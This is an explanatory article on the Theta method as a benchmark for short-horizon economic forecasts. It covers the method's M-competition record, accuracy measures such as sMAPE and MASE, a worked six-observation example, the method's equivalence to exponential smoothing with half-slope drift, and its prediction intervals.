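# The Theta method as a benchmark for short-horizon economic forecasts, and its record in forecasting competitions

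## What a benchmark forecast is for, and how accuracy is measured

The Theta method extrapolates a single time series, such as annual output or monthly sales, using only its past values. It averages a straight-line trend with a smoothed estimate of the series' recent level. It became a standard benchmark after producing the lowest average error in the M3 forecasting competition, whose results came out in 2000. Anyone who makes or judges forecasts one or two periods ahead will want to know when Theta is a suitable benchmark and when another simple method would be a fairer or harder test.

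The method comes from the National Technical University of Athens. In 1997, Vassilis Assimakopoulos asked Kostas Nikolopoulos, a student he supervised there, to build a new method for forecasting single series that would win the M3 competition, which was about to open. Nikolopoulos and Thomakos, in *The θ-legacy*, describe much experimenting before the method took shape. The theory of why it works came later. Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos (2000) published the method in *The theta model*. They created versions of a series with the curvature reduced or increased by a coefficient, θ, but the same mean and slope. They then extrapolated each version separately and combined the forecasts. For M3 they used two versions, a straight line (θ = 0) and one with doubled curvature (θ = 2).

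The M-competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, are contests between forecasting methods on large collections of real time series. Entrants get the early part of each series, and the organisers score the forecasts against later values that they withheld. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports the first competition, which used 1,001 series. It followed a smaller study that Makridakis and Michèle Hibon had presented to the Royal Statistical Society, in which one person ran every method. After suggestions from the discussion there, experts ran their own methods in the first M-competition. M3 had 3,003 series, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page, and M4, held in 2018, had 100,000. An institute at the University of Nicosia organised M4 with support from a forecasting unit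 at the Athens university where Theta began, and Assimakopoulos is a co-author of the organisers' report, *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020). These ties are less worrying because the organisers released the series and the outcomes, so anyone can recompute the scores.

### Why an error figure needs a benchmark

A benchmark forecast is easy to produce and reproduce, and a new method must beat it before its accuracy counts as evidence of skill. The comparison helps separate the forecaster's skill from the difficulty of the series, since both affect the size of the error. For example, an average error of 1 percent is poor for consumer spending if spending usually changes by 0.6 percent from one quarter to the next, because repeating last quarter's figure would have missed by only 0.6 percent. The same error would be very good for a commodity price that typically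 moves 8 percent in a quarter.

Whether forecasters appear skilled can depend on the benchmark. Zarnowitz (1967), in *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, compared several groups of American business forecasters with mechanical extrapolations. One group's annual forecasts of gross national product for 1953–63 had a root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of $16.71 billion. That was about a third lower than the $24.60 billion error from repeating the last known level, but 9 percent higher than the $15.31 billion error from adding the average past change to that level.

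Zarnowitz treated the crudest extrapolations as minimal standards, which could screen out bad forecasts but not certify good ones. His ideal yardstick was the extrapolation that gets the most out of a series' own record, because whatever a forecaster adds beyond it must come from judgement or knowledge of the economy. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, similarly calls for tests to use reasonable alternatives. Nobody knows the ideal extrapolation, and the case for Theta is that it may be an easy-to-compute approximation.

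The benchmark must also start from the same information as the forecast. Zarnowitz first computed his benchmarks for industrial production as if the forecasters' latest figure were for the third quarter, although people forecasting at the end of the year might already know November's. When he let the benchmarks start from November too, the forecasters' error relative to the last-value benchmark rose by as much as half. The forecasters were still more accurate, but much of their apparent advantage had come from having more recent data.

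### The simplest benchmarks

An invented annual index has the values 100, 104, 103, 107 and 110. The random walk (naive) forecast is that every future value will equal the last observed one, so it is 110 for each of the next two years. For seasonal data, the M-competitions use Naive2, which is the same forecast made after seasonal adjustment.

A random walk with drift adds a constant amount for each period ahead, usually the average past change. Here the changes are +4, −1, +4 and +3, which average 2.5, so the forecasts are 112.5 and 115. This benchmark beat Zarnowitz's forecasters. A random walk without drift tends to forecast too low when a series is growing. Adding drift corrects this but makes the errors larger when the series turns down.

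A first-order autoregression makes the next value a linear function of the current one:

next value = a + b × current value

The forecaster estimates a and b by regression on past data. If b lies between 0 and 1, the forecast moves part of the way back towards a long-run mean of a / (1 − b). With the made-up values a = 21 and b = 0.8 (five observations are far too few to estimate them), that mean is 105, and the forecast for next year is 21 + 0.8 × 110 = 109. For two years ahead, the forecaster puts the first forecast back into the formula, which gives 21 + 0.8 × 109 = 108.2. If b = 1, the autoregression becomes a random walk with a as its drift. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, remark that sophisticated methods of economic forecasting often fail to beat a simple autoregressive model.

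Simple exponential smoothing (SES) matters most for what follows, because Theta contains it. It keeps a running estimate of the series' level and revises it with each new observation:

level = α × newest value + (1 − α) × old level

The smoothing parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newest observation. SAS's *Equations for the Smoothing Models* also gives the formula in an equivalent form, which adds a fraction α of the latest forecast error to the old level. With a starting level of 100 and α = 0.5, the level of the index goes to 102, 102.5, 104.75 and 107.375. The last figure is the forecast for every future year, since SES has no trend. Substituting the formula into itself shows that the level is a weighted average of past values whose weights decline geometrically: 0.5 on the newest, 0.25 on the one before, then 0.125, and so on back to the starting level. At α = 1 the old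 level drops out and SES is the random walk. With a smaller α, SES filters out more of the noise but trails behind a rising series, as it does here.

### Four measures of error

Suppose a consultant forecast 112 and 116 for the two years, and the outcomes were 113 and 114. The consultant's absolute errors were 1 and 2 points.

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) expresses each absolute error as a percentage of the average size of forecast and outcome. With y for the outcome, f for the forecast and H for the number of forecasts,

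sMAPE = (100 / H) × Σ |y − f| / [(|y| + |f|) / 2]

The consultant's two terms are 1/112.5, or 0.89 percent, and 2/115, or 1.74 percent. The sMAPE is their average, 1.31 percent.

The name "symmetric MAPE" is misleading because the measure penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. The low forecast shrinks the denominator. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 110 scores 10/105, or 9.5 percent, and a forecast of 90 scores 10/95, or 10.5 percent. The measure is symmetric in that swapping the forecast and the outcome leaves the score unchanged, which is not true of the ordinary percentage error. Goodwin and Lawton (1999) pointed out the asymmetry in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, before the M3 results appeared. The bias hardly matters for short-horizon forecasts of a smooth aggregate, where misses of 2 points either side of 100 score 1.98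 and 2.02 percent.

Values near zero cause a bigger problem, and growth rates are often near zero. If output grows by 0.1 percent and the forecast was −0.1 percent, the sMAPE is 200 percent, the worst possible score, for a miss of 0.2 percentage points. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, describes further faults, mostly with count data, and concludes that the measure is "either unnecessary or dangerous". Anyone reading about the M-competitions will still encounter the sMAPE, because M3 and M4 both used it.

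Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) as a replacement. It divides the average absolute error by the average error that a seasonal naive forecast, one that repeats the value from the same season a year earlier, made within the sample:

MASE = average of |y − f| ÷ average in-sample |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ|

Here m is the number of periods in the seasonal cycle, which is 12 for monthly data, 4 for quarterly and 1 for annual. The index's past changes were 4, 1, 4 and 3 points in size, an average of 3. The consultant's average error is 1.5, so the MASE is 0.5. Because the denominator uses changes rather than levels, the MASE can be calculated for series with zeros or negative numbers, but not for a series that never changes.

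A method can beat the naive forecast and still have a MASE above 1. The denominator is the naive forecast's average one-step error over past data, while the forecast being scored may cover a period that is harder to predict or a longer horizon. Growth in the series can also raise the score. Castle and colleagues derive the approximate MASE of a one-step random walk forecast when the distribution of growth rates is steady. By their formula, 40 years of growth averaging 3 percent give an expected score of about 1.7, because the typical change in points is much larger at the end of the sample than it was on average. It is safer to compare a method's MASE with the benchmark's own MASE over the same periods.

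The overall weighted average (OWA) does this. The organisers ranked M4's point forecasts by it, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page:

OWA = ½ × (sMAPE ÷ sMAPE of Naive2 + MASE ÷ MASE of Naive2)

Annual data need no seasonal adjustment, so Naive2 is the plain random walk. Its errors of 3 and 4 points give an sMAPE of 3.13 percent and a MASE of 1.17. The consultant's OWA is ½ × (1.31/3.13 + 0.50/1.17), or 0.42. An OWA below 1 means the forecasts were more accurate overall than Naive2's. In M4, the sMAPE and MASE in this formula were averages over many series.

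Relative RMSE, the measure Zarnowitz used, is a method's root mean squared error divided by the benchmark's:

relative RMSE = √(average of (y − f)²) ÷ √(average of (y − benchmark forecast)²)

The consultant's ratio against the random walk is √2.5 ÷ √12.5, or 0.45. Squaring the errors gives large misses extra weight. The ratio suits one or a few series over many dates, and it can be interpreted only if the benchmark is named. All the forecasts for the invented index compare as follows.

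| Forecast | Year 1 | Year 2 | sMAPE (%) | MASE | OWA | RMSE relative to random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | 112 | 116 | 1.31 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Random walk | 110 | 110 | 3.13 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random walk with drift | 112.5 | 115 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| First-order autoregression | 109 | 108.2 | 4.41 | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| SES, α = 0.5 | 107.4 | 107.4 | 5.55 | 2.04 | 1.76 | 1.74 |

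The consultant's error was less than half the random walk's but twice the drift forecast's. The accuracy measures rank the forecasts in the same order here because the example is small and well behaved, but Castle and colleagues warn that the measures will not agree in general.

None of the four measures shows whether a forecast moved at the right time. In Zarnowitz's data, the forecasters who did worse than the drift benchmark had predicted changes in national product that correlated 0.64 with the actual changes. The correlation for the benchmark, which forecast nearly the same change every year, was 0.18. The forecasters knew something about the business cycle, but the RMSE didn't reflect it because their forecasts were biased.

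### One forecast date or many

Two forecasts from one date are also very little evidence. A fixed-origin evaluation cuts off the data at one date and forecasts every horizon from there. With 40 quarters of data and a cutoff after the 32nd, this gives eight forecasts, but only one is one quarter ahead and only one is two quarters ahead. That can be enough in a competition, where results are averaged over thousands of series, but it is too little for someone with a single inflation series.

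Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the forecast from successive dates, each time using only the data available then. In a 40-quarter series, moving the origin one quarter at a time from quarter 32 to quarter 39 gives eight forecasts that can be checked at one quarter ahead and seven at two. The evaluator can average the errors at each horizon separately.

The choice of forecast date can affect the results even when the collection of series is very large. Castle and colleagues forecast the yearly series of M3 and M4 one year ahead from successive origins near the end of each series, and found that the accuracy ranking of the methods could switch from one origin to another. The variation was about as large across M4's 23,000 yearly series as across M3's 645. They conclude that success on one sample is not enough to support a claim.

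In a rolling evaluation, the evaluator can re-estimate the coefficients at each origin or keep them and update only the data. The estimation sample can grow with each step or keep a fixed length by dropping its oldest values. Tashman complained in 2000 that researchers had not formally analysed these choices, which made studies hard to replicate. Statistical agencies also revise economic data, so the figure for a given quarter in today's database may not be the one a forecaster had at the time. Zarnowitz started his last-value benchmark from the preliminary estimates for that reason.

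## Computing a Theta forecast step by step

A Theta forecast needs only a regression on time, simple exponential smoothing (SES) and an average, so a spreadsheet is enough for a series without seasonality. Fiorucci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2016), in *Models for optimising the theta method*, set out the procedure below and call it the standard Theta method. Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos used this version for M3's monthly series.

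1. Test the series for seasonality. Annual data skip this step.
2. If the series is seasonal, estimate a factor for each season by classical multiplicative decomposition and divide the data by these factors.
3. Fit a straight line, A + Bt, to the adjusted series by least squares. This is the θ = 0 line.
4. Build the θ = 2 line by doubling each observation's deviation from the straight line.
5. Extend the straight line into the future, and forecast the θ = 2 line with SES.
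6. At each horizon, average the two forecasts with equal weights.
7. If step 2 removed a seasonal pattern, multiply the forecasts by the factors for their seasons.

### Testing for and removing seasonality

The test uses autocorrelations. The autocorrelation at lag k, written rₖ, measures how closely a series correlates with its own values k periods earlier. In a seasonal series each December resembles other Decembers, so the autocorrelation at a lag of one year tends to be large. With m periods in a year and n observations, the series counts as seasonal if

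|rₘ| > 1.645 × √[(1 + 2(r₁² + … + rₘ₋₁²)) / n]

The multiplier 1.645 sets the confidence level at 90%. If the test's assumptions hold, it will classify about one non-seasonal series in ten as seasonal. The formula includes the shorter lags because a series whose neighbouring values are correlated can easily produce a large autocorrelation at the yearly lag by chance, so it needs a higher threshold. Suppose 40 quarters of data have autocorrelations of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 at lags of one, two and three quarters. Their squares add up to 0.5, so the threshold is 1.645 × √(2/40), or 0.37. If those three autocorrelations were zero, the threshold would be 0.26.

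Castle and colleagues write the test in squared form, comparing n × rₘ² / (1 + 2(r₁² + … + rₘ₋₁²)) with 2.706, the 10% critical value of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Because 2.706 is the square of 1.645, the two forms give the same answer. The exact cutoff affects borderline cases. Fiorucci and colleagues rounded 1.645 to 1.64 and thereby obtained exactly the numbers of seasonal series that the method's inventors had reported for M3 (555 of the 756 quarterly series and 780 of the 1,428 monthly ones). The test also has weaknesses, notably with strongly persistent series.

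Classical decomposition starts from a centred moving average covering one year. For quarterly data this average spans five quarters, with half weight on the first and last so that every season counts equally. For example, if the values from one first quarter to the next are 90, 100, 104, 110 and 94, the average centred on the third quarter is (45 + 100 + 104 + 110 + 47) / 4 = 101.5. The actual value, 104, is 1.025 times that.

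The forecaster computes such a ratio for every quarter except the first two and last two, where the moving average lacks enough data, and then averages the ratios for each season. Suppose the four averages are 0.93, 0.99, 1.03 and 1.07. Their mean is 1.005, and dividing each by 1.005 gives seasonal factors that average exactly 1. The third-quarter factor becomes 1.025, so the seasonally adjusted value for the third quarter is 104 / 1.025, or 101.5. If the Theta forecast of the adjusted series for a future third quarter is 103, the final forecast is 103 × 1.025 = 105.6.

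The factors multiply the level, so the procedure assumes that seasonal swings grow in proportion to the series. It also needs several years of data. Hyndman's *R/theta.R*, the Theta code in a widely used R package, treats a series as non-seasonal unless it covers more than two full years. *R/benchmarks.R*, a copy of the M4 organisers' benchmark code, requires at least three.

### The two theta lines

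Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos defined a theta line through second differences. A second difference is the change in the change: if a series rises by 2 and then falls by 1, the second difference is −3. It measures how sharply the series bends at that point, and for a straight line it is always zero. With Y for the (seasonally adjusted) series and ∇² for the second difference, the theta line Z(θ) satisfies

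∇²Zₜ(θ) = θ × ∇²Yₜ

The M3 entry used two lines, with θ set to 0 and 2. Setting θ to 1 leaves the series unchanged. In *Forecasting with a hybrid method utilizing data smoothing*, Spiliotis, Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos (2019) write that coefficients between 0 and 1 are suited to finding the long-term trend, while coefficients above 1 emphasise short-term features such as the current level.

Second differences alone don't determine a theta line, since adding any straight line to a series leaves its second differences unchanged. The general solution is therefore θYₜ + a + bt, with a and b still to choose. The inventors chose the theta line closest to the original data, meaning the one that minimises

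Σ [Yₜ − (θYₜ + a + bt)]² = Σ [(1 − θ)Yₜ − a − bt]²

As Advanced Financial Econometrics' *The Theta Method* (2020), a set of lecture slides, points out, this is an ordinary regression of (1 − θ)Y on time. A regression of Y itself on time gives the intercept A and slope B, and multiplying the dependent variable by (1 − θ) multiplies both coefficients by the same amount. So a = (1 − θ)A and b = (1 − θ)B, which gives the closed form

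Zₜ(θ) = θYₜ + (1 − θ)(A + Bt)

Fiorucci and colleagues credit this solution to Hyndman and Billah (2001), in *Unmasking the Theta method*, who complained that the original description took several pages of algebra and was hard to follow. The formula is easier to interpret after a rearrangement:

Zₜ(θ) = (A + Bt) + θ × (Yₜ − A − Bt)

A theta line is thus the fitted straight line plus θ times each observation's deviation from it. The deviations from a least-squares line average zero and have no linear trend, so multiplying them by any value of θ does not change the mean or slope of the series.

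Averaging the θ = 0 and θ = 2 lines gives back the original series:

½(A + Bt) + ½[2Yₜ − (A + Bt)] = Yₜ

The usual argument for equal weights is that they restore the original series. Fiorucci and colleagues show that for lines with coefficients θ₁ (below 1) and θ₂ (1 or more), only one pair of weights does this, with (θ₂ − 1) / (θ₂ − θ₁) on the θ₁ line. When the coefficients are 0 and 2, each line gets a weight of one half. With any other weights, the combination misses each past observation by an amount proportional to its deviation from the straight line. Giving the straight line 60% of the weight, for example, would shrink every deviation by a fifth.

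Equal weights reproduce the past data exactly, but other weights might forecast better. In *Optimizing Theta Model for Monthly Data* (2013), Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos had a program choose the weights separately for each monthly M3 series, using the last 12 observations of the fitting sample as a trial period. The average sMAPE fell from 13.85 percent with equal weights to 13.65 percent when they limited the weights to between 45 and 55 percent, but rose to 14.00 percent when they allowed anything from 30 to 70 percent. Because they compared the ranges using these same scores, even the small gain from the narrow range may be partly luck, and equal weights seem hard to improve on by much.

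### A worked example with six observations

Take a non-seasonal series with the values 100, 102, 101, 104, 105 and 107 in periods 1 to 6. Its mean is 103.17. The least-squares slope is

B = Σ(t − 3.5)(Yₜ − 103.17) / Σ(t − 3.5)² = 23.5 / 17.5 = 1.343

and the intercept is A = 103.17 − 3.5 × 1.343 = 98.47. Extending the line gives 98.47 + 7 × 1.343 = 107.87 for period 7 and 109.21 for period 8.

The θ = 2 line is twice the series minus the straight line. For example, the observation in period 3 is 1.50 below the straight line, so the θ = 2 line is 2.99 below it, at 99.50. The second differences of the θ = 2 line are −6, +8, −4 and +2, twice those of the series (−3, +4, −2 and +1), as the original definition requires.

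The next step is to apply SES to the θ = 2 line. This example uses a fixed α of 0.5 and takes the line's first value, 100.19, as the starting level. Each new level is then the average of the previous level and the newest value.

| Period | Series | Straight line (θ = 0) | θ = 2 line | SES level of θ = 2 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99.81 | 100.19 | 100.19 |
| 2 | 102 | 101.15 | 102.85 | 101.52 |
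| 3 | 101 | 102.50 | 99.50 | 100.51 |
| 4 | 104 | 103.84 | 104.16 | 102.34 |
| 5 | 105 | 105.18 | 104.82 | 103.58 |
| 6 | 107 | 106.52 | 107.48 | 105.53 |

The last level, 105.53, is the SES forecast for every later period. The Theta forecasts are the averages:

period 7: ½ × (107.87 + 105.53) = 106.70

period 8: ½ × (109.21 + 105.53) = 107.37

The simple benchmarks give rather different forecasts from the same six observations.

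| Forecast | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SES, α = 0.5, started at 100 | 105.38 | 105.38 |
| Theta, α = 0.5 | 106.70 | 107.37 |
| Random walk | 107 | 107 |
| Random walk with drift | 108.4 | 109.8 |

The one-step Theta forecast is lower than the last observation even though the series has been rising. With α at 0.5, the SES component lags well behind the data, and the straight line makes up only part of the difference. The forecast rises by 0.67 between one and two steps ahead, half the slope of the fitted line, because the SES component is flat and only the straight line rises. This is why the method is equivalent to SES with drift, as Hyndman and Billah showed.

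The one-step Theta forecast is 1.32 above the plain SES forecast entirely because Theta extends the straight line along its own slope, to 107.87. If the forecaster instead used SES on both lines, with the same α and each run started at the line's first value, the average would equal the plain SES forecast. In this example, SES would forecast 105.22 for the straight line, and averaging that with 105.53 for the other line gives 105.38. The difference of 1.32 is half the gap between 107.87 and 105.22.

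### Choosing α and the starting level

In practice the forecaster estimates α from the data. For each trial value, SES produces a one-step forecast of each point on the θ = 2 line from the points before it, and a numerical search finds the α that minimizes the sum of squared errors. In the example, with the starting level kept at 100.19, the best α is about 0.73. The SES forecast rises to 106.61, and the Theta forecasts become 107.24 and 107.91.

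However, six observations are too few to estimate α precisely. The sum of squared errors is 42.3 at the best value, 45.8 at α = 0.5 and 47.4 at α = 1. With only five errors, these differences are too small to rule out either alternative, but the one-step forecast moves from 106.70 to 107.67 over that range of α.

Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos compared four criteria for choosing α on the monthly M3 series. Squared error worked best, even though competitions score the method by sMAPE. It gave an average sMAPE of 13.85 percent, compared with 14.91 percent for in-sample sMAPE and 15.77 percent for the ordinary absolute percentage error. Keeping α between 0.1 and 0.9 made little difference, lowering the squared-error figure to 13.82 percent. The SES routine in Fiorucci and Louzada's R package, documented in *Forecasting Time Series by Theta Models*, keeps α between 0.1 and 0.99 by default.

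SES also needs a starting level. One convention, used in the example, sets it equal to the first observation. Another estimates it together with α. Here that gives a starting level of 100.8 and an α of 0.70, and the forecasts are still 107.2 and 107.9 to one decimal place.

The choice of starting level matters more when α is small or the series is short. After n observations, the starting level has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ in the SES forecast, and half that in the Theta forecast. With six observations, the weight in SES is 1.6 percent at α = 0.5, but 53 percent at α = 0.1. The table shows how the example changes if the forecaster starts from the series mean instead of the first value of the θ = 2 line.

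| α | Starting level | SES on θ = 2 line | Theta, one step | Theta, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.19 (first value) | 105.53 | 106.70 | 107.37 |
| 0.5 | 103.17 (mean) | 105.57 | 106.72 | 107.39 |
| 0.1 | 100.19 (first value) | 101.78 | 104.82 | 105.50 |
| 0.1 | 103.17 (mean) | 103.36 | 105.61 | 106.29 |

At α = 0.5 the change is 0.02. At α = 0.1 it is 0.79, more than the half-slope that Theta adds for each further period. With 60 observations, the starting level's weight at α = 0.1 would be 0.2 percent, so it matters little for most monthly series. It matters more for short annual series, especially when the estimated α is low.

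Averaged over many series, these choices make little difference. Castle and colleagues, who set the starting level so that the first one-step error is zero, got an sMAPE of 16.72 percent on M3's yearly data, compared with the 16.62 percent Hyndman and Billah had reported. On the monthly data, Fiorucci and colleagues got 13.83 percent, compared with the 13.85 percent published for the original entry. They attributed the difference to different software and different estimation of α and the starting level. The effects may not average out for a single short series, so anyone benchmarking one should record α and the starting level along with the forecast.

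Programs also differ in which series they smooth. Hyndman's code and statsmodels, a Python library, fit SES to the seasonally adjusted series itself and add the trend afterwards. For a given α, and with each run started at its first value, this gives the same forecasts as the steps above. The estimate of α can differ, however, because the θ = 2 line has the same trend as the series but twice the noise around it. For the six observations, applying least squares to the series itself raises α to 1 and changes the Theta forecasts to 107.7 and 108.3. Estimates near 1 also occur in long economic series. In the statsmodels worked example, also titled *The theta model*, α is 0.62 for monthly American housing starts and 0.9999 for the logarithm of quarterly consumer spending.

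## What the forecast assumes: smoothing plus half the trend

Some programs can smooth the series itself and add the trend afterwards because of a result that Hyndman and Billah proved. A standard Theta forecast is a plain SES forecast plus a drift of half the fitted slope. For a forecast h periods ahead from n observations,

Theta forecast = SES + (B/2) × [h − 1 + 1/α − (1 − α)ⁿ/α]

Here SES is the simple exponential smoothing forecast of the (seasonally adjusted) series, with smoothing started at the series' first value, and B is the slope of the least-squares line. Anyone who uses Theta therefore assumes that the series will grow from its smoothed level at half its average past rate.

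### Deriving the formula

The weights in SES depend only on α, so if one series is twice another minus a straight line, its SES forecast is twice the other's SES forecast minus the SES forecast of the line. The θ = 2 line is 2Yₜ − (A + Bt), so averaging its SES forecast with the extended straight line gives

Theta forecast = SES of the series + ½ × [A + B(n + h) − SES of the straight line]

The remaining step is to find how far SES lags behind a straight line. It starts at the line's first value, so at first there is no gap. In each later period the line rises by B, which widens the gap, and the SES update then closes a fraction α of it:

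new gap = (1 − α) × (old gap + B)

After n observations the gap is B × [(1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … + (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹], which sums to B × [1/α − 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ/α]. The extended line is Bh above its last fitted value. Adding Bh to the gap and halving the total gives the drift term in the formula.

In the six-observation example, α is 0.5, the slope B is 1.343 and the plain SES forecast is 105.375. For a one-step forecast, the bracket is 0 + 2 − 0.031 = 1.969. Multiplying this by half the slope, 0.671, gives a drift term of 1.322. The forecast is therefore 105.375 + 1.322 = 106.70, the same as the result of the longer procedure.

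The last term in the bracket comes from the start of the series and soon becomes negligible unless α is small. With six observations and α = 0.1, it reduces the bracket for a one-step forecast from 10 to 4.7.

The same forecast can come from putting the drift inside the smoothing:

level = α × newest value + (1 − α) × (old level + B/2)

forecast = level + h × B/2

This is the usual form of SES with drift. In the example, the final level is 106.03 rather than 105.375 because the drift has already offset part of the lag. Adding 0.671 gives 106.70, as before. Fiorucci and colleagues show that the two forms agree for any starting level of the θ = 2 line if the drift version starts from the average of that level and the intercept A.

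Nikolopoulos and colleagues revisited the equivalence in 2011 in another paper called *The theta model*, on supply-chain planning. They reported that Theta did better than SES with drift by 0.30 percent on M3's quarterly series and by 0.36 percent on its "other" series, those without a stated frequency. The equivalence requires the same α, matching starting levels and a drift of exactly B/2, so these differences don't contradict the algebra. When Fiorucci and colleagues fixed the drift at B/2, both methods had an sMAPE of 9.23 percent on the quarterly series and 4.93 percent on the "other" series.

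### What the level and the trend contribute

If a long series rises by exactly B each period, SES lags behind the latest value by B(1/α − 1). The next value is another B higher, so the SES forecast is too low by B/α. Theta adds B/(2α), which removes half of this shortfall. Theta also removes half of the shortfall at every longer horizon. The table gives the amounts in multiples of B.

| α | SES too low by, one step | Theta adds, one step | SES too low by, two steps | Theta adds, two steps |
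|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 2.25 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

When α is low, most of the one-step addition corrects the lag in the level. Only B/2 of it is growth beyond the forecast date, and moving from one step to two adds only another B/2. Accuracy at short horizons therefore depends mainly on how well the forecaster has estimated the current level. In the six-observation example, raising α from 0.5 to its best-fitting value of 0.73 changed the one-step forecast by 0.54, nearly as much as an extra period of drift. The trend matters more at longer horizons. In the same example, the drift term grows from 1.3 at one step to 7.4 at ten.

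When α is 1, the Theta forecast is the last value plus B/2 for each period ahead, which is midway between the forecasts of a random walk and a random walk whose drift is the fitted slope, B. Estimates of α are often near 1 for long economic series, so Theta forecasts for these series are close to the average of two of the simplest benchmarks.

### The implied model

SES with drift is the best forecast for a particular kind of series. Write ε for the shock in each period, meaning the part of the new value that nobody could have predicted from the past. Each value equals the previous level plus the drift plus a shock, and the level moves by the drift plus α times the shock. Subtracting one period's equation from the next gives

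Yₜ = Yₜ₋₁ + B/2 + εₜ + m εₜ₋₁, with m = α − 1

This is an IMA(1,1) with drift, a random walk in which part of each shock is reversed or extended one period later. (Here m is a coefficient, not the number of seasons as in the earlier formulas.) At α = 0.5, m is −0.5, so a shock of 2 points raises the series by 2 now and by 1 permanently, with the other point disappearing in the next period. At α = 1, the whole shock is permanent.

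Franses (2019), in *IMA(1,1) as a new benchmark for forecast evaluation*, explains why economic data might behave like this. If a series combines permanent shocks with temporary noise, such as measurement error, its changes are negatively correlated from one period to the next, and m is negative. When the shocks and the noise have equal variance, m is −0.38, so α should be 0.62. Franses's benchmark has no drift, however, so its forecasts match those of SES, and they match Theta's only if the fitted slope is zero.

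Franses also describes a case that Theta cannot represent, in which averaging a random walk over time makes its changes positively correlated. If monthly values follow a random walk, for example, successive changes in their quarterly averages have a correlation of 0.21. This corresponds to an m of about 0.22 and an ideal α of 1.22, which is above the limit of 1. An estimate of α at or near 1 can therefore be a sign that recent changes tend to continue and that standard Theta does not account for this.

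The drift is the stranger part of the model, because a line fitted to a series with a constant drift of B/2 would have a slope of about B/2, not B. If growth stays at the fitted rate, Theta's forecasts will be too low on average. The model is useful for computing forecasts and intervals, but halving the slope is not a sensible way to estimate a constant drift.

### Prediction intervals

The model also gives a range for the outcome. The one-step error is just the next shock. The two-step error is the second shock plus α times the first, because the first has moved the level by that amount. Continuing in this way, the error variance h steps ahead is

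[1 + (h − 1)α²] × σ²

where σ² is the variance of the shocks. A 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this. At α = 0.5 the two-step interval is 12 percent wider than the one-step interval, and at α = 1 it is 41 percent wider.

In the example, the drift version's five one-step errors after the first observation are 1.33, −1.01, 1.83, 1.24 and 1.95. The average of their squares is 2.29, so σ is about 1.51. The 95% interval is 103.7 to 109.7 for the first period ahead and 104.1 to 110.7 for the second.

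These intervals are probably too narrow. Fiorucci and colleagues derive them by treating the fitted line as fixed and the shocks as independent and normally distributed with mean zero. With six observations, the slope and α are both very uncertain, and the formula doesn't account for that. The errors above are also not true forecast errors, because the slope comes from a line fitted to all six observations. These errors average 1.07 rather than zero because half the trend was not enough for a series that kept rising.

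The formula also doesn't allow for a change in the growth rate after the forecast date, or for shocks larger than a normal distribution would produce. Castle and colleagues examined the residuals of their forecasting method on M4's yearly and quarterly series. The normal distribution fitted well within about two standard errors of zero, but large residuals were more common than it predicts. They widened their intervals, choosing the amount by testing on held-back data. A Theta user can do the same with errors from a rolling-origin evaluation.

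Hyndman's code adds the drift to the forecast but takes σ² from a plain SES fit, whose errors include the lag behind the trend. In the example, at the same α, σ would be 2.44 instead of 1.51, making the interval 61 percent wider. The extra width may make up for some of the uncertainty that the formula omits, but only by accident, because it depends on how steep the trend is. For seasonal data, the code multiplies the central forecast by the seasonal factor but does not scale the width of the interval. In a season with a factor of 1.2, the interval is a sixth narrower than it should be.

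### Why half the trend might work

The most persuasive explanation for why halving the trend works is that growth rates change. Suppose a series rises by 3 points a period for 20 periods and then by 1 point a period for another 20. The fitted slope is 2, and half of it is 1, which matches the current growth rate. If growth had instead sped up from 1 to 3, the fitted slope would still be 2, and Theta's drift of 1 would be only a third of the current growth rate. Halving therefore works well if trends weaken more often than they strengthen.

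Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, offer evidence that trends commonly fade. They fitted damped-trend smoothing, which multiplies the trend by a damping parameter, φ, at each further step, to all 3,003 M3 series. A φ of 1 leaves the trend intact. The best-fitting version damped the trend or drift in 84 percent of the series when they started each fit from a line through the first five observations, and in 70 percent when they used a line through all the observations. SES with an undamped drift, the form that Theta takes, fit best for only 2 percent of the series with the first starting method and 12 percent with the second. These results support weakening the trend, but not specifically halving it. Theta's reputation also rests on its performance on the M3 series, so the results are not independent evidence about other data.

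Gardner and McKenzie's theory is that a series consists of runs of steady growth that end at random. If a run continues for another period with probability φ, and growth otherwise drops to zero, expected growth is φ times the current slope in the next period, φ² times it in the period after, and so on. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, gives the average length of a run as φ / (1 − φ), which is four periods when φ is 0.8. Total expected growth over one, two and three periods is then 0.8, 1.44 and 1.95 times the current slope. Setting aside the correction for lag, Theta would add 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the slope. Theta's total exceeds the damped trend's only from the sixth period, because Theta's drift never fades. On this theory, half the slope is too little for forecasts one or two periods ahead unless growth is very unstable.

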